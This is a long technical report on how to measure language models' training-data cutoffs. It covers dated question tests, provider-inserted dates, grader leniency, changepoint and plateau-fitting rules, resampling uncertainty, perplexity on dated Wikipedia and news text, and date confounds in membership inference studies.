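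The tester should disable search in the settings, check the logs for tool calls, and include a few questions about events from the past week. Codex also gives the model a command-line tool by default, so the tester has to block network access for commands too. Jia warns that several services for 2026 models turn on search or other tools by default. Jia used plain text completion for all 15 models.

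### Dates and news that the provider inserts

Providers sometimes add text to a developer's prompt. In August 2025 a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *TO OPENAI*, reproduced a message inserted into calls to GPT-5 that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as October 2024 and the current date as 15 August 2025. The programmer Simon Willison published a similar text that another user had extracted, and noted that getting GPT-5 to output it was very difficult. OpenAI had also done this before GPT-5. A reply written on the company's behalf in the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* confirms that OpenAI added a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to prompts for GPT-4o mini and had failed to document it.

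A developer can't always override the date that OpenAI inserts into the prompt. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a forum post from February 2026, a developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models did so. GPT-5 mini returned 12 February, the date in OpenAI's message, with the explanation that this message took precedence.

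An inserted date contains no news, so it can't supply the answer to a question about an election or a share price. But it spoils any test that asks the model to guess the current date, so Shankar left recent OpenAI models out of such a test. A stated cutoff may also make a model decline questions it could have answered.

The chat template, the code that puts a user's message into the format the model expects, also gives many open models a date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six such models on four standard benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming. They changed only the date in the prompt, using dates between 2024 and 2026. A median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong when one date was replaced with another. Even moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Most of these changes canceled out,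 so overall accuracy typically moved by only 2.3 percentage points.

For a month of 200 questions, that would mean about 13 changed answers, but the score would differ by only about 5, which is less than one standard deviation of pure guessing. This error is small as long as it affects all months alike. It may not if a tester runs the January questions on Monday and the June questions on Thursday, because the prompts are then different. The effect could also be larger for questions about recent events, which the four benchmarks don't test.

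Zahran and colleagues examined eleven evaluation packages and leaderboards and found that none fixes the date by default. When they held everything constant, including the date, their reruns gave identical text. They recommend fixing, logging and reporting the date.

The tester can print and read the complete prompt for an open model. For an API model, a simple check is to ask for today's date without supplying it. If the model answers correctly, something has inserted the date. Inserted news is harder to detect, but a hidden prompt has room for only a few facts. If a model can name the winner of an election but no other events from that month, the tester should suspect that the prompt supplied the result, and ask about smaller events from the same week.

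### Lenient graders

A grader's mistakes matter most after the boundary, where almost no free-text answers are right. If a grader wrongly accepts 5% of wrong answers, a model that knows nothing will appear to know 5% of the facts.

The usual check is to compare the grader with people. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a grader and a person agree on 88% of answers and would agree on 37% by chance, kappa is 0.51/0.63 ≈ 0.81. Pęzik and colleagues got values of 0.81 and 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3. They chose the grader's prompt and temperature to maximize this agreement, so the figures may slightly overstate it. A kappa for the whole question set is also a poor guide to agreement in the late months, where one type of error can dominate.

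The grader may also lack the knowledge to catch an error. George Foreman died in March 2025, but Pęzik and colleagues put the knowledge boundary of the grader, DeepSeek-V3, at July 2024. When a model replies that Foreman is still alive, the grader has to rely entirely on the reference answer in the grading prompt to reject the reply.

Pęzik and colleagues' further-trained Mistral model got the full two points for 20 of its 252 late answers and one point for another 27. It therefore averaged about 0.27 points, although it should have known almost none of the answers. They still found the boundary because the score before it was much higher, but they might not have with a weaker model. A person can correct the late scores with little work by rereading all the late answers that got any marks, 47 in this case.

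### Settings that move the date

A model's answers can depend on how the tester runs it. Jia varied several settings and recorded the effect on the measured boundary and on other results. The main other result was a "date trigger", which measures how much more pessimistic a model's market forecasts become for crisis months than for calm months when the prompt reveals the date.

| Setting | Change | Effect on other results | Effect on the measured boundary |
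|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision (Qwen3.6-27B) | 16 bits instead of 8 | Date trigger fell from 19.3 to 5.6 points | None |
| Numerical precision (Qwen3.6-27B) | 4 bits instead of 8 | Date trigger fell from 19.3 to 17.2 points | At most one month |
| Answer parser (two Gemini models) | Looser rule for reading replies | Recall rate rose from 34% to 43% for one and from 92% to 95% for the other | None |
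| Replies per question (three models) | 40 instead of 20 | Not reported | At most one month |
| Sampling temperature (three models) | 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 1.0 | Not reported | Four months for one model |

Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter, and providers often reduce it to save memory. In this test, precision changed how the model used a date but hardly changed where its knowledge ended. That is reassuring, but the test covered only one model.

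The parser extracts the answer from the model's reply. Jia's stricter parser rejected 25.7% of one Gemini model's replies because of their format, and these were counted as failures to recall. The boundary stayed the same because the recall rate still collapsed in the same month. Losing a quarter of the answers could easily move the boundary in a test where it depends on a small difference in accuracy.

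Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0 the model always takes the most probable word, and at 1 it picks words in proportion to their probabilities. Jia's boundary depends on how often a model recalls an outcome over many replies, so it makes sense that temperature can shift it. Changing the threshold from 10% to 5% or 20% also moved the boundary, by at most a month for nine of twelve models but by up to nine months for Kimi-K2.6.

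The evidence on how reasoning affects the results is less complete. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the tester or the provider limits how many tokens they may use. When Jia asked Kimi-K2.6 to work out the date of a set of economic figures, it used up 16,384 tokens without answering in 256 of 258 cases. The recall questions still worked on this model and gave a boundary of February 2025. But Jia noticed that reducing a model's reasoning budget could completely change which outcomes it recalled, which could move a boundary, although Jia doesn't give a figure. Shankar got an implausibly late date for GPT-5.6 Luna and attributes this to the model's high error rate at low reasoning effort.

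The tester can't always choose these settings. In Li and colleagues' runs, OpenAI's server set the temperature for the GPT models, and DeepSeek's reasoning mode ignored the value they requested. The settings a tester can control should be the same for every month. When three Qwen3.5 models kept getting stuck in loops, Li and colleagues added a repetition penalty and reran all the months from the beginning. Rerunning only the months with many failures could have created an artificial difference between months.

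### What to record

Another tester needs these details to repeat a measurement or to find out why a second one disagrees:

- the model's full ID, the company that served it, and the name and version of the software used to reach it
- the date of every run
- the numerical precision, if known
- the complete prompt, including the chat template and any date in it
- the setting for web search and other tools, with the log of tool calls
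- the reasoning level and the token limits, including any that the provider fixes
- the temperature, other sampling settings, random seeds and number of replies per question
- whether the model could answer "I don't know"
- the parser version, and how many replies were invalid, cut off or repeated, month by month
- the grader's model version, prompt and temperature, and its agreement with human raters
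- the version of the question set, and the scores of the control models on the same questions

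## Reading a date from the curve of answers

After grading, a tester has an average score for each month or quarter and needs a rule that turns these scores into a date. Almost any sensible rule gives the same month if the model's knowledge ends abruptly, but two sensible rules can give dates several months apart if the knowledge fades over half a year.

The four research teams whose tests appear above each use a different rule. An invented curve shows how much this matters. Suppose a model answers four-option questions about 17 months, from January to May of the next year, and its scores contain no noise:

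| Month | Jan–June | July | Aug | Sept | Oct | Nov | Dec–May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% | 71% | 62% | 52% | 43% | 34% | 25% |

From December on, the model does no better than blind guessing.

### Fitting steps

Pęzik and colleagues assume that a model's scores drop suddenly at the end of its training data. They look for the drop with a changepoint algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which cuts a series into segments and describes each segment by its mean. For shifts in the mean, the usual version looks for the cuts that minimize

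cost = Σ (score in month t − mean of its segment)² + β × (number of steps)

Each extra step improves the fit a little, so without the penalty β, the best solution would have a step wherever two neighboring months differ.

PELT works through the series from left to right. For each month t, it finds the cheapest way to divide everything up to t, using the results it has stored for earlier months:

F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + C(s+1, t) + β]

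Here C(s+1, t) is the sum of squared errors for a single segment from month s+1 to month t, and F(0) is −β so that the first segment adds no penalty. The algorithm also drops every s that can no longer be part of the best solution, which saves time without changing the result.

Fitting a single step to the invented curve gives a total squared error of 1,744 with the step after July, 1,124 after August, 1,167 after September and 1,781 after October. The best single step therefore falls between August and September, with a mean of 76.6% before it and 31.0% after it. August's 62% is closer to the higher mean, and September's 52% to the lower one. A tester can report the step as August, the last month before it, or September, the first month after it.

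The penalty β determines how many steps PELT finds. With no step, the errors add up to 9,940. One step reduces that total by 8,816, and the best pair of steps, after July and after October, reduces it by another 804. PELT finds one step if β is between 804 and 8,816, and at least two if β is smaller.

A single gradual decline can therefore show up as two steps. This probably happened with Grok 4. On Pęzik and colleagues' leaderboard, where 2 is a perfect score, its average fell from 1.71 in October 2024 to 1.25 in November, 1.00 in December and 0.23 in January 2025. PELT detected steps at 18 November and 1 January. Pęzik and colleagues treat the two as one gradual decline and date the cutoff to late 2024. Steps a year or more apart are harder to explain this way.

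The dates are given to the day because the researchers run PELT on the scores of individual questions, ordered by date, rather than on monthly averages. But there are only about seven questions a week, so the exact day means little.

### Fitting two plateaus and a slope

Li and colleagues allow for a gradual decline. They fit a curve with a high plateau, a straight slope and a low plateau:

accuracy(t) = low + (high − low) × clip[(B − t)/(B − S)]

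S is the last month of the high plateau, and B is the first month of the low one. The clip function replaces values above 1 with 1 and below 0 with 0, so the curve is flat before S and after B. Each plateau must last at least two months, which leaves 105 possible pairs of S and B in a 17-month window. A computer tries every pair, finds the best high and low levels for each, and keeps the pair with the smallest squared error.

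For the invented curve, the best fit has S in June, B in December, a high level of 80% and a low level of 25%. September is month 9, so its fitted value is 25 + 55 × (12 − 9)/(12 − 6) = 52.5%. The fitted curve is always within about half a percentage point of the invented one.

Li and colleagues report B as the model's boundary, which for this curve is December. They accept the date only under three conditions. First, a separate test must show that accuracy really fell. Second, when they refit the curve with a low plateau of at least three months, neither S nor B may move by more than one month. Third, S may not be as early as the window allows, because the fit would then have too few months to establish the high level. Of the nine models with a boundary in their main results, eight kept the same dates in the second fit, and the ninth's dates moved by one month.

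The curve can level off above 25%. If it levels off at 35%, the boundary is the month in which it reaches 35%, although the model may still know some of the later facts.

### Halfway between past accuracy and chance

Qian and colleagues compare a model with its own past performance. They measure its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and set a threshold halfway between that level and chance:

threshold = chance + (past accuracy − chance)/2

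The boundary is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold. With a past accuracy of 80% and a chance level of 25%, the threshold is 52.5%. Applying the rule month by month to the invented curve gives August, because September's 52% is just below the threshold.

Smoothing can shift this result. Averaging each month with the one before it gives 57% for September and 47.5% for October, which moves the boundary to September. A threshold of 43.3%, one third of the way up from chance, also gives September.

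The midpoint has the advantage of adapting to the model. A strong model that falls from 90% and a weak one that falls from 40% both reach their boundary when they have lost half of their lead over chance. But the weak model's threshold is only a few points above chance, so lucky guesses in a single quarter can push its accuracy over the threshold. When Qian and colleagues lowered the threshold to one third, the boundaries of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved by at most one quarter. Thresholds below one third gave unstable dates.

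### The last month above a fixed threshold

Jia reads the date as the last month in which a model's recall rate is above 0.1. Each month has 20 replies, so the model must say in at least three of them which way the market moved. The recall rate measures only how often the model states an outcome, and Jia's separate check against chance pools all the months before the cutoff.

This rule doesn't work directly on four-option questions, because a model that guesses is always above 10%. The tester first has to remove the lucky guesses, which leaves the share k of the facts that the model knows:

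k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75

For the invented curve, k is 24% in October, 12% in November and zero in December. The last month above 10% is November.

A low threshold sets the date from the tail of the decline, where a few well-remembered months can decide it. It works best for models whose recall drops suddenly from nearly everything to nothing. Kimi-K2.6 stated an outcome in only 33% of its replies even for months up to the end of 2024, which may be why its date moved by as much as nine months when Jia varied the threshold.

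### Which date to use

| Rule | Date for the invented curve |
|---|---|
| End of the high plateau | June |
| Midpoint between past accuracy and chance | August |
| Single step | Between August and September |
| Last month with recall above 10% | November |
| Start of the low plateau | December |

These dates span six months, and all are valid. Someone who relies on the model for facts should use June, since its answers get worse after that. Someone who needs events the model hasn't learned about should start no earlier than December. The midpoint and the single step are useful for comparing models but are poor choices for either of these purposes, because in September this model still knows more than a third of the facts.

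The choice of rule for dating the cutoff hardly matters when scores fall sharply. GPT-4o's average score on LLMLagBench was 0.97 in October 2023 and 0.07 in November. PELT dates the drop to 29 October, and October is also the last month in which the model scored above half its 2021–2022 average.

GPT-5's decline is much more like the invented one. Pęzik and colleagues list averages of 1.86 for May 2024, 1.46 for June, 0.91 for July, 0.89 for August, 0.51 for September, 0.36 for October, 0.29 for November and 0.03 for December. PELT finds steps in June and October. Half of the model's 2021–2023 average is 0.88, so the midpoint rule gives August, whose average is just above that. The scores reach the floor in December. OpenAI's declared cutoff, 30 September 2024, falls partway through the decline. On financial facts, Qian and colleagues put the boundary in the third quarter of 2024, which agrees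 well with the August date that the same rule gives for news.

### How uncertain a date is

A different set of equally good questions would have given somewhat different monthly scores, and perhaps a different date. Li and colleagues estimate this variation by resampling. For each month and subject area, they draw 50 questions at random from the original 50, putting each one back after drawing it, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. They then repeat the entire analysis on the new set, including the test for a decline and the choice of window. After 1,000 repetitions, they report how often the analysis produced a date and the range that contains the middle 90% of those dates.

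For Claude Haiku 4.5, tested in 2026, the full set of questions gives February 2025. The model's accuracy fell from 37.0% for January to 27.2% for February. In the resampling, 89.6% of the repetitions produced a date, 45.7% produced exactly February 2025, and 74.3% came within a month of it. The middle 90% of the dates run from July 2024 to April 2025. February 2025 is the best single estimate, but a date in the summer of 2024 remains possible.

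The range leaves out the repetitions that found no date, about one in ten for Haiku 4.5. If the analysis often fails, a narrow range can therefore make the date look more certain than it is. The analysis can also find a date in nearly every repetition but still give a wide range. For Qwen3.5-122B, 99.6% of the repetitions found a date, but only 38.2% came within a month of the official estimate of December 2025, and the range starts in February 2025. The model's accuracy almost certainly fell, but the month in which the fall ended is less certain.

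Ranges also prevent false comparisons. Qwen3.5-397B came out in the same month as the 122B model, but its boundary is April 2025, eight months before the smaller model's. The larger model's range, February to July 2025, lies entirely within the smaller one's, so the difference may well be noise rather than a sign that Alibaba trained the smaller model on newer text.

Resampling measures only the uncertainty from the choice of questions within each month. If all the questions for one month are too hard, every resampled set will have the same problem. If the real decline doesn't look like two plateaus and a slope, every repetition will use the same wrong shape. The model's settings add uncertainty too. Jia saw a four-month shift after changing the temperature.

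Fitting each half of the data separately is another good check on the date. For Claude Haiku 5.5, all the questions together give June 2026, but the Chinese half gives March and the US half gives May. The combined date is oddly later than both, most likely because each half has only 100 questions a month, so the fitted date can easily shift. The range for the combined date, March to July 2026, covers all three results.

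Pęzik and colleagues list a single day for each step, without a range. Their paper dates the only step of gpt-oss-20b to 30 July 2023, while their updated online leaderboard gives September 2023, which gives some idea of the noise. The model is weak, averaging only 0.34 before the step, so a few answers can move the date.

### When there is no date to report

Some curves don't support any date. Li and colleagues found no significant decline for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, although they tested it on every month from January 2023 to March 2026. Only 7.2% of the resampled sets gave a date. The right conclusion is "no decline found", not that the model's knowledge continues to March 2026.

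Their test for a decline shows why weak models often end up here. It compares average accuracy before and after a possible split. If d is the difference between the two averages, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of questions on each side, the p-value for the difference is at most

p = exp[−2d² / (1/N₁ + 1/N₂)]

The p-value for each split comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded scores and is therefore conservative. A 13-month window has ten possible splits, because each side needs at least two months. The first window's allowance is 2.5%, so after Holm's correction the best split needs a p-value of at most 0.25%. If the split has six months with 1,200 questions on one side and seven months with 1,400 on the other, the average score must fall by at least 6.8 percentage points.

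Accuracy in the earlier months must also be significantly above chance, which with 1,200 questions means at least 30%. A model that knows only 5% of the facts and guesses the rest averages 28.75%, so this window would normally give no date for it, however abruptly its knowledge ended. More questions or a longer window would lower the threshold.

Haiku 4.5 was close to this limit. Li and colleagues analyzed its answers about the Chinese and US markets separately and found no significant decline in either set. Its average accuracy was 29.0% on the Chinese questions and 32.0% on the US ones.

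PELT can fail to find a step for the same reason. It found none for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose average score on LLMLagBench was 0.04 out of 2 and so could hardly fall.

In other cases accuracy clearly falls, but the date of the decline remains unclear. Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the economy and public policy declines significantly, but the fitted slope begins at the earliest point the window allows, so the high plateau may have ended before the window began. Li and colleagues therefore report no date for this subject. Extending the window backward might reveal the date.

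The end of the window can also cause trouble. The boundary of August 2026 for Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge of the economy and policy is the latest possible, because the questions stop in September and the low plateau needs two months. The fit therefore can't distinguish a decline that ended in August from one that was still going on. A tester in this position should repeat the analysis once questions for later months are available.

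### Three dates for Llama 70B

Meta declares a cutoff of December 2023 for both Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Three studies measured the cutoff of one or both models and got very different dates.

| Study | Model | Material | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pęzik and colleagues | Both | News | Last PELT step | September 2023 |
| Qian and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | Economic figures, share prices, Federal Reserve decisions | Midpoint | Second quarter of 2021 |
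| Jia | Llama 3.1 | Monthly direction of the market | Last month above 10% recall | December 2023 |

The difference between the two models is unlikely to matter. On the news questions, PELT placed the models' final steps on the same day and their earlier steps, both in February 2023, a week apart.

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules used to choose a date. Llama 3.3's average score on news fell from 1.54 in January 2023 to 1.18 in February and 0.61 in March. It then varied between 0.21 and 0.57 until September and was zero from October. Half of its 2021–2022 average is 0.70, so the midpoint rule would give February 2023, seven months before the last PELT step for the same answers, which is in September.

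That still leaves a gap of more than a year and a half between mid-2021 and February 2023. The subject matter probably explains most of it. Few pages mention exact monthly figures, and Llama 3.3 seems to have learned hardly any of them, from any period. It answered only 32% of the economic questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Because that margin is so small, a modest drop in coverage is enough to bring accuracy close to chance.

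Noise may have contributed. FinDendro has about 30 usable facts per quarter after mid-2021, so an average over two quarters rests on about 60 facts and has a standard error of roughly 6 percentage points. In a version of the test that states a past date, Llama 3.3 got 51% right before its boundary and 29% after it. Half of its lead over chance before the boundary is about 12 points, or two standard errors. One bad half-year could therefore have moved the boundary by a few quarters, but it couldn't have kept the average near chance for the following five years.

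Jia's date is the latest partly because the test asks for one very prominent fact a month, whether the market rose or fell, and because its rule accepts a small amount of remaining recall. The test also counts any outcome the model states, right or wrong. The directions Llama 3.1 recalled were right 68% of the time over all the months before the boundary, but that average doesn't show how accurate it was for late 2023. The model also gives December 2023 as its cutoff when asked, so it may have kept naming market directions up to that month.

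Llama 3.3's knowledge of news is good until early 2023, patchy from then until September and almost absent after that. The model is unreliable for exact monthly statistics, even from years well before the cutoff.

### Two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5

For Claude Haiku 4.5, Jia found a date of October 2024, and Li and colleagues found February 2025. This four-month gap could arise even if the model's knowledge didn't differ between topics.

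About one month of the difference comes from how the date is defined. Jia reports the last month in which the model still recalls something, while Li and colleagues report the first month in which accuracy has reached its low level. On the invented curve, the first rule gives November and the second gives December.

The other three months are well within the noise, since October 2024 lies inside the range that Li and colleagues report. Jia's questions also concern only the direction of the market, and Li and colleagues found no significant decline for this model on that subject. The difference in topic may have played a role, but there is no good evidence that it did.

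Li and colleagues' estimate is the same month that Anthropic declares as the cutoff for the model's reliable knowledge. The estimate has a range of nine months, so the exact match must be partly luck.

### Measured dates against declared dates

HindsightBench, published in July 2026, gives measured dates for twelve models. Seven of them have a declared date:

| Model | Declared cutoff | Measured by Jia | Difference |
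|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | May 2024 | 8 months earlier |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | June 2024 | 7 months earlier |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | 6 months earlier |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | 4 months earlier |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | October 2025 | 3 months earlier |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | None |
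| GPT-5.4 mini | August 2025 | September 2025 | 1 month later |

Of the seven models with a declared date, five have a measured cutoff before that date, one has a cutoff on it and one has a cutoff a month later. Jia doesn't treat the late result as meaningful, because changing the recall threshold can move a measured cutoff by a month. Anthropic gives two dates for the two Claude models, and the comparison uses the earlier one, which is for reliable knowledge. For the five models without a declared date, Jia measured cutoffs of April 2024 (Qwen3-30B-A3B), November 2024 (Qwen3.6-27B), December 2024 (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), February 2025 (Kimi-K2.6) and July 2025 (DeepSeek V4 Flash).

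The news questions support the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash. PELT also placed their last step in June 2024, and the model's average score fell from 0.57 in June to zero in July. This is good evidence that the model's useful answers end about seven months before its declared cutoff. It is weaker evidence about the training data, because the model declined 99% of the news questions after that point and may have learned more than its answers show.

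The twelve dates span 22 months, from December 2023 to October 2025, so no single test period is equally new to all the models. Jia gave models economic figures without a date and asked which month they came from. For the 17 months from February 2025, Claude Sonnet 5 named the right year in 11 of 16 valid answers, or 69%. Nine of those months were before its measured boundary, so some of the correct answers may reflect recall rather than inference. For the months after the boundary, the model named the right year in only three of eight.

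In Pęzik and colleagues' 2025 results, measured dates also tend to fall before the developer's stated cutoff. Of the 23 models for which they list such a cutoff, the last PELT step falls in an earlier month for 17, in the same month for three and in a later month for three.

The newest measurements, published by Li and colleagues in October 2026, don't follow this pattern. None of the five models with a declared date has an early boundary. The boundaries for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash match their declared months, and those for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol fall two and four months later than declared. But these boundaries mark the end of the decline in accuracy. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall after October 2025, eight months before its declared cutoff of June 2026. If the boundary were set at the end of the high plateau instead, Claude Haiku 5.5 would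 have one of the earliest boundaries relative to its declared date.

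## Measuring how well a model predicts dated text

Dated questions can't show where a model's knowledge ends if it answers too few of them correctly. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to answer questions. The tester gives the model text from known months and records the probability it assigns to each actual next token. This yields hundreds of measurements per document, even for a small model, and nobody has to write questions or grade replies.

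The drawback is that a text can be hard to predict for many reasons besides being written after the training data ends.

### From dated text to a curve

Cheng and colleagues published the method in 2024, and later work mostly follows it:

1. Collect documents for each month of a long period.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the opening of each document. Cheng and colleagues used the first 512 tokens of Wikipedia pages and the first 256 of news articles, which are shorter.
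3. Drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of each month's values, and average the rest.
4. Rescale each model's monthly averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
5. Find the month with the lowest value, or the month in which the curve begins to rise.

Trimming matters because a few odd documents can distort an average. A Wikipedia page sometimes turns into a bare redirect for a month, and its perplexity jumps. If 99 pages have a perplexity of 10 and one has 4,000, the plain average is about 50.

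The rescaling formula is

relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

It puts models with very different raw values on one chart. In this invented example, two models read the same pages as they stood in six different years:

| Version of the pages | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, average perplexity | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
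| Model A, rescaled | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Model B, average perplexity | 20.1 | 20.3 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.1 |
| Model B, rescaled | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Model A fits the 2020 version best, and its perplexity rises steadily for earlier and later versions. Model B's minimum in 2021 reflects a difference of only 0.1 and is probably noise, but rescaling makes it as deep as model A's. A tester should therefore publish the raw range next to the rescaled curve. Resampling the documents, as Li and colleagues resample questions, would show whether the minimum stays in the same year.

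### Versions of one page and new articles

Cheng and colleagues built two collections, and a date from one doesn't mean the same thing as a date from the other.

For Wikipedia, Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most heavily edited pages and downloaded each as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. Each page's topic stays the same, so its versions differ only in wording and facts. The lowest point of the curve is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. A minimum in 2019 means that the model best predicts versions of these pages from around 2019. Its training data may still include the 2020 versions in smaller numbers, and it may have learned about the events of 2020 from newspapers. The minimum is often shallow, so Cheng and colleagues advise treating it as a range of dates.

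For news, they took 500 *New York Times* articles a month from January 2016 to July 2020. Each month's articles are new and unrelated to the previous month's, so there are no competing versions. The tester looks for the point where perplexity starts to rise, because from then on the model is reading text it has not seen. The month with the lowest perplexity means little. If quarterly averages run 15.0, 15.1, 14.9, 15.0, 15.6 and 16.0, the minimum falls in the third quarter, but perplexity starts to rise after the fourth.

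The first design is needed to tell whether a model's knowledge of a frequently edited source is out of date, while the second is needed to find the date when unseen text begins.

### What the curves showed

The clearest results came from models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia all had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text from that month. Perplexity on the news articles rose in early 2020, when the Pile's last web crawl ends.

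The newer models of the time behaved differently. RedPajama's training data contained a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's minimum fell in mid-2019 because web crawls had supplied many older copies of the same pages. FalconRW's developers had removed everything from wikipedia.org, but the model still had a minimum around January 2020 because other websites republish Wikipedia's text.

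Cheng and colleagues could check these dates because the training data were public. They searched nearly four trillion tokens for near-copies of the 5,000 pages and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. The months with the most copies were broadly those with the lowest perplexity, which is strong evidence that the minimum reflects what the model was trained on. They also tested three models with open weights but undisclosed training data. Gemma's minimum fell in roughly 2021, and the minimums for Llama 2 and Mistral 7B were much earlier. Cheng and colleagues call these results speculative because they could not check them.

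The method doesn't need much text. With 100 documents a month, the curves of three models agreed with the full results, but with 50 they became unsteady. Model size hardly mattered either, since the smaller Pythia and LLaMA models had bumpier curves but their minimum was in the same place.

These models are old, and the Wikipedia test gives even earlier dates for somewhat newer ones. The table's figures come from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), which takes the first four Wikipedia dates from Cheng and colleagues and adds its own measurements for the last two.

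| Model | End of training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 2022 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

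Treating the Wikipedia minimum as the end of the training data gives an average error of 2.71 years across the 13 models that van Adrichem and colleagues compare. The error is six months for the five models trained on the Pile and about four years for the other eight. The pages that Cheng and colleagues collected also stop in April 2023, so a test using them could not have given a date of December 2023.

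I would not call this a failure of the method, since it was never meant to date the newest document.

Llama 3.1 8B predicts the May 2019 version of Wikipedia best, but the larger Llama 3.1 70B could answer some of Pęzik and colleagues' news questions from 2023. The date of the text a model predicts best doesn't measure how recent its knowledge is.

The last column comes from a test that van Adrichem and colleagues propose as an alternative. They give the model a phrase such as "In 1960 there" and record the probabilities of the next word. The past forms "was" and "were" are more probable after early years, and the estimate is the first year after which "is", "are" and "will" become more probable. The average error was about 10 months. Adding a month to the phrase reduced it to nine months, but produced an estimate of January 2029 for OLMo 2 7B. The test is quick and needs no dated documents,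 but it works better for years than for months.

### Checking models with a known cutoff

Researchers have since used perplexity curves to check point-in-time models, which are trained only on text available before a fixed date. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve such models, built for research on financial forecasting, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. The team selected web pages by crawl date, since a page fetched in 2015 can't contain news from 2016.

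Yan and colleagues then measured perplexity on headlines about listed companies for each quarter from 2013 to 2024. The 2020 model's perplexity starts to rise steadily around 2020. They report the same pattern for every cutoff year and also plot the 2017 model.

Comparing the models makes this convincing. All twelve were tested on the same headlines, but the point where the curve turns upward moves with the model's cutoff. If the headlines of 2021 were simply harder to predict, every curve would turn upward at the same point, an explanation that a single curve could not have ruled out.

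A model may have been trained on later text even if its surprise rises after its cutoff. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Its developers measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and found that it rose after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s. But *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model correctly names the US president in 1936. A model can learn a fact from a few leaked documents without a noticeable change in its average surprise over thousands of texts. Luo and colleagues therefore test their own model, which has a 1913 cutoff, for both surprise and recall of individual events. Benchmark builders and forecasters should also use both tests.

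### When later text is harder anyway

The most serious objection to the method is that topics and wording change over time. New products, politicians and diseases bring new words, and a model may predict articles about them poorly regardless of when its training data end.

The *New York Times* result is hard to interpret because perplexity rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web text ran out and Covid-19 filled the news. A model trained on several more years of text would have been a useful comparison. If its perplexity had also been higher on articles from spring 2020, the end of the Pile's web text could explain only part of the rise. Cheng and colleagues ran the news test only on models whose web data ended by 2020, because their set of articles ended that July.

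The Wikipedia design is less exposed to this problem because the topics stay the same. A steady change in wording would tilt the whole curve in one direction and would not easily produce a dip in the middle.

Drift can also hide a real boundary. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) scored 429 statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee from 2000 to 2026. They used versions of ChronoGPT, another family of point-in-time models, with known cutoffs. Perplexity was no lower for documents from before a cutoff than for later ones, and was usually higher, because the Fed's language had changed over the decades. A tester who had only these perplexity scores would have missed the cutoffs.

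### What membership inference got wrong

Researchers learned how large this effect can be from work on membership inference, the task of telling whether a particular document was in a model's training data. Membership inference scores are computed from the same token probabilities. The simplest score is the loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Another, Min-K% Prob, averages over only the least likely tokens, for example the lowest 20%. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random training document above a random unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

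Several early studies reported AUCs above 0.7, but they took the training documents from before a model's cutoff and the unseen documents from after it. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of having seen a document from the effect of its date. They compared seen and unseen Wikipedia articles of the same age, using the Pile's held-out test set, which comes from the same period as its training set. On the largest Pythia model, the best of five scores reached an AUC of only 0.579. When they replaced the unseen articles with ones created since August 2023, the AUC for the same score rose to 0.796.

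The later articles shared less wording with the training data. In the original test set, more than 30% of an unseen article's seven-word sequences also appeared in the Pile, compared with about 14% for the later articles. Lower overlap can produce the effect even without a difference in dates. When Duan and colleagues kept the period the same but chose unseen articles with little overlap, the AUC of the plain loss rose from 0.516 to 0.666.

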